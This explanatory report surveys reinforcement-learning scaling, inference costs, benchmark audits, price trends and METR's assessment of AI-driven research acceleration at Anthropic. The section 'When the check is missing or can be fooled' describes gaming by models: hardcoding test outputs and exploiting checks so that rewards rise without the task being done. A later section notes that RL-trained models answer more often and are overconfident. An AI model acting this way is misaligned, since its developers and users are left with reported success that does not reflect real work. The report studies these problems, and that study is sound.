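Ord's argument about compute does not depend on the exact exchange rate. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, ten times more of it raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once it takes as much as pre-training, ten times more multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further increases in reinforcement learning began to raise total compute sharply. Models have kept improving since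 then, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more reinforcement learning.

Ord also suggests that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, but this estimate is much less secure. It combines his own exchange rate with two earlier estimates of how inference compares with training, one of which came from programs that play board games.

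Khatri and colleagues had better data, because they ran the training themselves. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from about 53,000 mathematics problems. They then fitted this curve to its success rate on similar problems that they had held back:

R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the success rate before training and R_C is the rate after an amount of compute C. A is the ceiling that the rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example, the model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. The success rate is then 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 56.4% after 20,000 and 59.6% after 200,000, so the first tenfold increase in compute adds about 16 points and the second adds about 3.

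The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Developers could already make this kind of forecast for pre-training using scaling laws, but not for reinforcement learning. Ord's straight lines are compatible with such a curve if, as he assumes, they cover its steep middle part. The curve would then flatten as compute increased further.

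The ceiling applies only to one model, one set of problems and one way of training. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer reasoning also raised it, although progress was slower at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A better base model therefore makes reinforcement learning more productive, which fits Epoch AI's expectation that companies would return to larger models.

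More training problems may matter as much as more compute. Cheng and colleagues spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and found that the best number of answers per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. Using 2,048 answers per problem did no better than using 512. They had expected this because more attempts at the same problems can't replace new problems, much as a larger model needs more text in pre-training. Developers who turned to RLVR when good text became scarce may in time run short of problems that can be checked reliably and suit the model's level. Neither group tested models as large as those the leading companies sell, so it is unclear how soon this would happen.

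### When the check is missing or can be fooled

Many tasks have no dependable check. For example, a program can't reliably measure whether an essay is good or whether advice suits the person who asked. For such tasks, Guo and colleagues used a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers are better. Training against it for long led to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns high rewards without doing the task well. They therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each answer took too long, and R1 improved little on its predecessor in that area.

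Reward hacking follows from the formula for the advantage. Suppose that two of eight programs pass all the tests for a problem. One solves the problem in general, while the other has the expected outputs for those tests written into it. Both get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.73, so training makes both kinds of program more likely. If the second kind is easier to produce, it will turn up more often among later answers and receive more of the reinforcement. Meanwhile, the measured success rate rises, and only a better check would reveal the problem. The research group METR has caught models exploiting checks in this way in its own tests.

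A better check helps, but it still misses errors it doesn't test for. A program that compares only final answers gives the same reward to correct reasoning and to reasoning with two mistakes that cancel out. GRPO also applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, so a faulty step in a correct answer becomes more likely along with the rest.

### Costs to abstention and calibration

A simple right-or-wrong reward also scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. In the example with eight answers, both would get −0.58, while a guess has some chance of +1.73. This kind of training is therefore likely to make models abstain less often.

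Tu and colleagues looked for this effect in factual questions. They counted the questions each model left unanswered and compared models' accuracy on the questions they had all attempted. They also measured calibration error, the average difference between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, where zero is perfect.

| Model | Unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
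|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ordinary version | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled from R1 | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B model trained with RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary version | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Both 14B reasoning models attempted about a thousand more questions than the ordinary version, and were slightly less accurate and more overconfident on the questions that they and the ordinary version both attempted. Counting only correct answers might still have shown an improvement, because a model will get some of the extra questions right. That count would not reflect the loss to a user who had relied on the model not answering as a warning.

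Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause, however. The distilled model learned by imitating written reasoning, without reinforcement learning of its own, and it abstained just as rarely. Tu and colleagues say the problem is not unique to RLVR. Calibration also doesn't always get worse, since R1 was more accurate and better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, although it too left far fewer questions unanswered. R1 went through several kinds of training, so we can't tell from the table which of them improved its calibration. Its calibration error was still large, at 0.317, or about 32 percentage points on average.

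Developers could change the reward to give some credit for abstaining or to penalise confident mistakes. Tu and colleagues recommend this but did not test it.

### How many of the gains survive an audit

Tu and colleagues also checked whether published results for RLVR hold up under equal conditions. A developer can make a trained model look better by allowing it more attempts than the base model, choosing a favourable prompt or testing it on problems from its training data. Tu's team retested seven published models with the same checker, similar prompts and matched limits on computation, and averaged the results over 32 attempts at each problem.

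In the new test, a small model called Open-RS3 scored 30.9% on the 2024 AIME, down from a published 46.7%. Another, STILL-3, fell from 39.3% to 31.5%. Of the 14 results listed, eight fell and six rose, including one that went from 79.3% to 85.7%. An AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points, and changing the random seed or the settings can move a score by three to five points.

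These comparisons between a trained model's published score and its new one show that the published numbers are unstable, but they do not measure how much each model gained over its base model. Tu and colleagues also rely on earlier studies for the claim that several well-known gains shrink or disappear under equal budgets. They still consider RLVR effective for tasks with a good check.

They also tested for contaminated data by showing models only the first 80% of each problem and asking them to complete it and give the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older public set, but none from the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model came out. A Llama model scored 2.8% and 0% on the same two sets. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the AIME is harder and the end of an easy problem is easier to guess. But a model that can answer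 more than half of a set of problems without seeing them in full was probably trained on many of them.

This matters for the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, because much of the research on both sides uses Qwen models and older problems. If a base model has partly memorized an answer, it may produce it at least once in 256 attempts and appear to have had the ability all along. But contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also saw the base model catch up with the trained one when they tested a Llama model.

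## Spending more computation on each answer

Reinforcement learning teaches models to use long reasoning well, so people can get better answers by using more computation after training. They can let a model reason for longer, have it try several times and pick one result, or give it a scaffold with tools and a better memory. A developer pays for training once, but extra reasoning and attempts add to the cost of each answer.

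### Longer reasoning

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before they answer or act. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured its effect on five software tasks. On one task, the agent succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort when it had only the original bug report. With more structured instructions, it succeeded 99.6% of the time, so a clearer request helped as much as the extra reasoning. On most of the other tasks, the agent already succeeded almost every time, so extra effort could improve little.

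Spending more compute on each answer also brings diminishing returns. On OpenAI's chart for o1, each further gain of the same size took ten times as much compute. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which tracks results on a set of puzzle tests, notes that scores typically level off as thinking time grows.

### Many attempts and a checker

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

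pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The user benefits only if a person or program can recognise a correct answer, because an attempt picked at random is still correct only 20% of the time.

A benchmark average can't simply be used as p in this formula. A model that always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest also averages 20%, but it still solves only 20% when given ten attempts at each problem.

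Sometimes a program can do the recognising, for instance by running thorough tests on code. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also lets through a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If p is 0.2 and f is 5%, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04), or 83%. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't raise this share. On a harder problem, where p is 1%, only 17% of the answers the same checker accepts are correct. Extra attempts look most attractive on hard problems, but these need a much stricter checker.

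### Voting

Without a checker, the user can sample many answers and take the most common one, as DeepSeek did to raise R1-Zero's score on the AIME. Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most attempts fail. A right answer that comes up 20% of the time will win a large vote if no wrong answer reaches 10%, but not if one wrong answer comes up 30% of the time.

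The simplest case has one right answer, one wrong answer and independent attempts:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 | Vote of 101 | At least one right in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% | 92% |

At 40%, at least one of the answers is almost always right, but the right answer is less likely to win when more answers are included in the vote. Voting also makes the system more consistent in both rows, which in the second row means that it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time.

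A model that doesn't know the answer to a question can still choose the same wrong option most of the time, so users can't rely on a close vote to show when it is guessing. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, put the same multiple-choice questions to models repeatedly and found that their wrong guesses weren't always spread evenly across the options.

### Different models, similar mistakes

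Polling different models should help if they make different mistakes. If fifteen models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

Votes among real models are much less accurate than they would be if the models' errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of its questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that figure overstates the group's ability, because with 15 models and a short list of options, one will often guess correctly. The comparison with the best model is slightly unfair to voting, since a user may not know in advance which model is best.

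The pattern also appears outside Colombian law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large public collections of test results and on a set of résumés. Some of the overlap in errors came from models being related. Two related Llama models, for example, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

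More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. This limits how well one leading model can check another, because the second model is likely to miss the mistakes they share. Voting can still remove random errors, and a weaker but less similar model may be a more useful check than its score suggests.

### What a scaffold adds

A scaffold can improve results without making the model reason more. The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Its score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

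In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on these games. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it spent much of its effort working out the same game again at every move. The scaffold also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings to keep the reasoning between actions and to summarize the record when it grew too long (compaction). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

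OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, then measured the effect itself. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds on games that are not public. Its Standard harness lets every model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that OpenAI built, including retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs below, with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

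| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% without any reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above its best score in the standard scaffold. The better results also cost less. On the runs that both scaffolds solved, including the public games, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. More reasoning lowered the cost in most cases, presumably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish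 it.

The scaffold accounts for only part of the gain. In the standard scaffold, Astra scored about 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%, and OpenAI's scaffold added another 37 points. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which combines the effects of changing the model and changing the scaffold. Other scaffolds may do as well as OpenAI's. Strands Agents, which makes one, claims 99.95% for Anthropic's Opus 5, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard, though this is a vendor's result for its own product.

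Tools can change what a model does as well as what it remembers. A separate scaffold called PRO-LONG let Astra run code, and Astra used it to write programs for individual games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted guards' movements. ARC Prize treats these runs as results for the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no such help.

ARC Prize now publishes scores for both scaffolds. The standard one is better for comparing models, while the adapter is closer to how OpenAI's customers use Astra. ARC Prize also warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A high score on them doesn't show that the same memory features would work as well on a messy office task.

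### Ord and Epoch AI on the source of the gains

If longer reasoning has produced most of the recent progress, sustaining it could become expensive. Ord made this case in October 2025 by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base. He estimated how much better the newer model would be than the older one with answers of the same length, then how much it gained from writing longer ones.

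| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens, so most of the gain required more computation each time the model was used.

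The percentages depend on how one divides the credit. Much of the gain needed both the training and the longer reasoning, and Ord's method assigns all of this shared part to inference. That is reasonable for working out who pays, but it doesn't mean that longer reasoning would have worked without the training. The evidence also comes from only one pair of models.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that reinforcement learning opens up harder tasks largely by letting models use longer outputs, which have to be paid for each time. Its main objection is that the price of a given ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell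 roughly threefold in eight months.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of having a model do a given task generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Developers can lower the cost by distilling a large model into a smaller one, training models to reason more briefly, and running them on better chips with more efficient software.

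The reply also questions Ord's 10,000-fold figure for reinforcement learning, because the charts behind it had few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and better training methods could have changed the slope since then. This is a fair objection to the figure, but it does not affect the comparison of the two Claude models.

Much of the disagreement comes from considering different users. Someone who needs the same task done every month will see its price fall, but someone who always wants the best available result may keep paying a high price, because each new model makes a more demanding task possible. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A cheap model may therefore be less dependable than the expensive one it replaces, even if their scores are the same.

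### Falling prices and larger bills

Studies of AI prices reach very different results because they hold different things constant. The simplest measure is the price of a token, but a newer model may need many more tokens to answer a question, or far fewer. Tokens also differ in price. In the low-effort runs described in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, 90% of the tokens were stored input that the model reread at a discount. Output made up under 4% of the tokens but more than half the cost.

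Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by pricing whole benchmark runs between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best score for their cost, the price of a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond and about twelvefold a year on mathematics. The 90% interval for GPQA Diamond is 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold, and the data for a set of software tasks were too sparse to establish that the price fell. After accounting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, the researchers attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

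Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this can happen even as the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues' data also provide a check on Ord's estimate that longer reasoning accounted for 92% of the gain on their mathematics test. When they held the cost of a run constant, progress slowed by about half on GPQA but by only about 15% on the mathematics test. The results are compatible because Ord counted tokens at one moment, while Gundlach and colleagues counted dollars over 19 months. As tokens became cheaper during that period, models used much more reasoning in mathematics without a matching rise in cost.

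A newer Epoch AI study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman with Luke Emberson, 2026), estimates an even faster decline, with the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks falling 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes an example from the report. In January 2025, o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna got roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question.

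This measures the lowest price of reaching a given test score, which is not what most customers are buying. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that developers may tune models for well-known tests, although the report argues that this can't explain the whole decline. Prices also fall fastest for new abilities, by about 66% a quarter, slowing to 32% a quarter after two years.

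The decline looks much smaller for the market as a whole. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given level of capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models entering the market at similar prices. In the first seven months of 2026, Zhu's index didn't fall.

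Part of the difference is that Zhu averages over many models while Epoch AI follows the cheapest. This can't explain the whole difference, because the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data became only about 37% to 57% cheaper per token each year. Some of the rest could be because newer models need fewer tokens for the same score, as on FrontierMath. The studies also use different tests and periods.

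| What the study prices | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average list price of a token | Up about 7% | Zhu |
| A token at a given level of capability | Down about 40% | Zhu |
| The cheapest way to reach a given test score | Down about 5- to 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The cheapest way to reach a given test score | Down about 13-fold | Roodman |
| A test run with the best available model | Up 3- to 18-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
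| A completed task at a given level of capability | Unclear | Zhu |

The last row is closest to what a business wants to know but has the weakest evidence. Zhu withdrew an earlier result for completed tasks. In the revised version, one estimate shows a fall and two show rises, and all are compatible with no change. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options, so it can't confirm or refute the 13-fold decline.

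### From a training cost to a running cost

Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model that then answers ten billion questions. Training adds one cent to the cost of each answer. If longer reasoning raises the cost of running the model from one cent to a dollar per answer, the same ten billion answers cost almost $10 billion more. A company can limit this cost by using long reasoning only for questions where the benefit justifies it, but it pays the full cost of a larger training run whatever questions users ask.

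Spending more compute on inference therefore avoids the economic limit on pre-training, but it is limited by what customers will pay per answer. For any given task, that limit keeps loosening. Distillation also turns some of the running cost back into a training cost, because a developer can pay once for an expensive model's reasoning and train a cheaper model on it. Companies are still spending on training too. Epoch AI estimates, according to the Hindustan Times, that the cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to raise the price of the most advanced models soon, especially for agents that work with long records, and everyday users to move to smaller models.

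Models may also cost more to run because they are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task. A model that costs $20 for a day's work is no less efficient than one that costs $1 for ten minutes' work. In a further analysis of METR's tests, Redwood Research estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete successfully half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have grown longer.

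On those figures, computation is still cheap compared with labour, but half the attempts fail, so a success takes two attempts on average. If each attempt costs 3% of a person's pay for the task, the computation for a success costs 6%. Somebody also has to check which attempt worked. If checking a result takes a tenth as long as doing the task, checking two costs 20% of that pay, more than three times the cost of the computation.

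## How far capability has advanced since 2024

Scores on hard tests have risen quickly in the two years since late 2024, which is evidence that AI progress did not stall. But most of these tests use tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result, and outsiders can't tell how much each new method contributed to the rise.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, is informative for only a few years, because models fail nearly all of a hard one when it is new and the best models later all score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one, much as an exam board can compare students who took different exams. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

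Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects from a model on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its value on the index), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from the test results. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

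Two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI is an older set of visual puzzles. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Value on the index | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to a gain of 68 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 36 on WeirdML. Another 20 points would add only 27 percentage points on ARC-AGI, because few puzzles would be left to solve. Someone looking only at ARC-AGI might think progress had slowed.

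The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so its upward trend is a finding, unlike the trend in the training compute estimates that Epoch AI infers from benchmark scores. A single scale is reasonable because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. Between benchmarks from different fields, the median was 0.68.

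However, the size of a point depends on the index's formula. A different formula could stretch one part of the scale and shrink another, so a claim that progress has doubled in speed is true only on this scale. The index can also rise because developers have tuned their models to well-known tests.

The frontier of the index is the highest value any model has reached by a given date. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, points out that the frontier began to climb about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. It rose in a roughly straight line before and after that change. The reports of disappointing new models therefore came out at about the time measured progress sped up. They could still have been accurate about pre-training, since the index counts gains from every source.

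### Large gains and odd failures

Scores on individual tests have also risen quickly, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford HAI's 2026 report. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks done through a computer's command line, the success rate rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% in the 2026 report. Agents solved 93% of a set of cybersecurity problems, up from 15% in 2024. The best models also matched or beat people on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics.

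Anthropic reports similar gains from its own tests, including one in which each new model tries to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic also says Claude's success rate on its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic had filed to go public days before.

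Yet the same AI Index reports that AI still does badly at telling the time, learning from video, planning over several steps, financial analysis and some expert-level exams. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, such as folding clothes, but this is weak evidence about language models because robots also have to see and grip things. The failure to tell the time is more revealing, because a person who could solve competition mathematics could almost certainly read a clock. People tend to judge someone's general ability by their best work, but a model's best work is a poor guide to its general ability.

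These figures date from April 2026, and particular weaknesses can disappear within months once developers train for them. Newer tests examine a weakness that may be harder to remove. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates METR's capability tests. METR's earlier suite consisted of self-contained tasks that a program could score. The new suite adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review.

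The models kept improving quickly on tasks whose results can be definitively checked. They did worse at designing new tests of AI systems for METR, whose staff considered none of the results useful, and they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did make some progress at designing tests. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. OpenAI has reported a similar gap, with its models doing less well on real work from employees than on METR's original tasks.

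One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, so developers have improved AI most on such tasks. Another is that judgment is harder. Either way, the record since 2024 is strong evidence of progress on well-specified tasks but much weaker evidence about work whose quality is hard to measure.

### Dividing up the credit

The record doesn't show how much of the progress came from pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better scaffolds. A full experiment would test all 16 combinations of having or lacking each of these four improvements, and several would need their own pre-training run at enormous cost. Even then, there would be no single way to divide the gain among the four, because some of it needs both reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

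Outsiders could make rough estimates if the companies published how much computation they used and how their models scored at each stage, but the companies are publishing less. Lynch reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates major developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year.

Ord compared two Claude models, Gundlach and colleagues studied prices, and ARC Prize tested two scaffolds. Each study covers a small part of the question. Combining their results would be misleading because they concern different models and tasks, and one study measures prices while the other two measure scores.

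METR came closest to having the necessary data when it studied Anthropic in 2026. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw figures on the efficiency and strength of Anthropic's pre-training and reinforcement learning over time, and on the computation used in each area. But METR was investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic removed most of the relevant evidence from the public version of the study.

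### Whether AI now speeds up its own development

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If this makes research faster, each improvement in the models helps produce the next. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, especially in an extreme form where AI systems develop their successors without people.

Much of the early evidence measured activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. A model can write a lot of code that does little to improve the next model.

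Surveys of staff have a different weakness. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of one because of its sample size and question framing, and because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. In informal polls that October, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated their own productivity gain at about twelvefold on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence.

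A large productivity gain for individuals can also translate into a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose AI makes half of a research project twelve times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of the original time, so it is only 1.8 times faster. A long training run, for instance, takes the same time however quickly someone wrote the code for it.

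Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement. The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that its central estimate was just below two times and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. Yet the private version also said that an overall factor above two seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In September, according to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Opus 5.5.

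The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

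METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

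The result depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and was 1.4 with models from all developers included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The estimate also assumes a sudden change at one date, but Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that a real acceleration may be more gradual and need other methods to detect.

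Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further cautions from METR. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. A calculation in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased internal models.

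### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by increasing its training compute faster than before. It guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, the remaining 20% of the acceleration would have brought it to 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI would then have made it about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate for the total, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.1.

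Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains the reasoning that METR could share. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted.

Another explanation, from Nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic may simply have gotten the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. The 2024 acceleration of the frontier came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in a similar way until late 2025. Few people credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents at the time were not good enough to help much.

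This weakens the argument from persistence. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, apparently without much help from agents, so a lasting acceleration doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. But Anthropic was already selling a reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in early 2025, so the explanation only works if the company scaled up the method much later than it adopted it. nostalgebraist also relies on a few public scores, while METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning that may rule out the explanation.

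Readers can't check METR's work because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said publishing the causes would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. METR said that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

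Future data could help separate the explanations. A late gain from reinforcement learning should raise the rate of progress once and then leave it roughly steady, as it did at OpenAI. If AI's contribution is growing, progress should keep accelerating even when spending on computation does not. One year of scores from one company is too little to tell whether the rate rose once or is still rising.

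The answer matters for Anthropic, whose safety policy ties stronger precautions to a threshold of this kind. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

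### What people conclude from the gains

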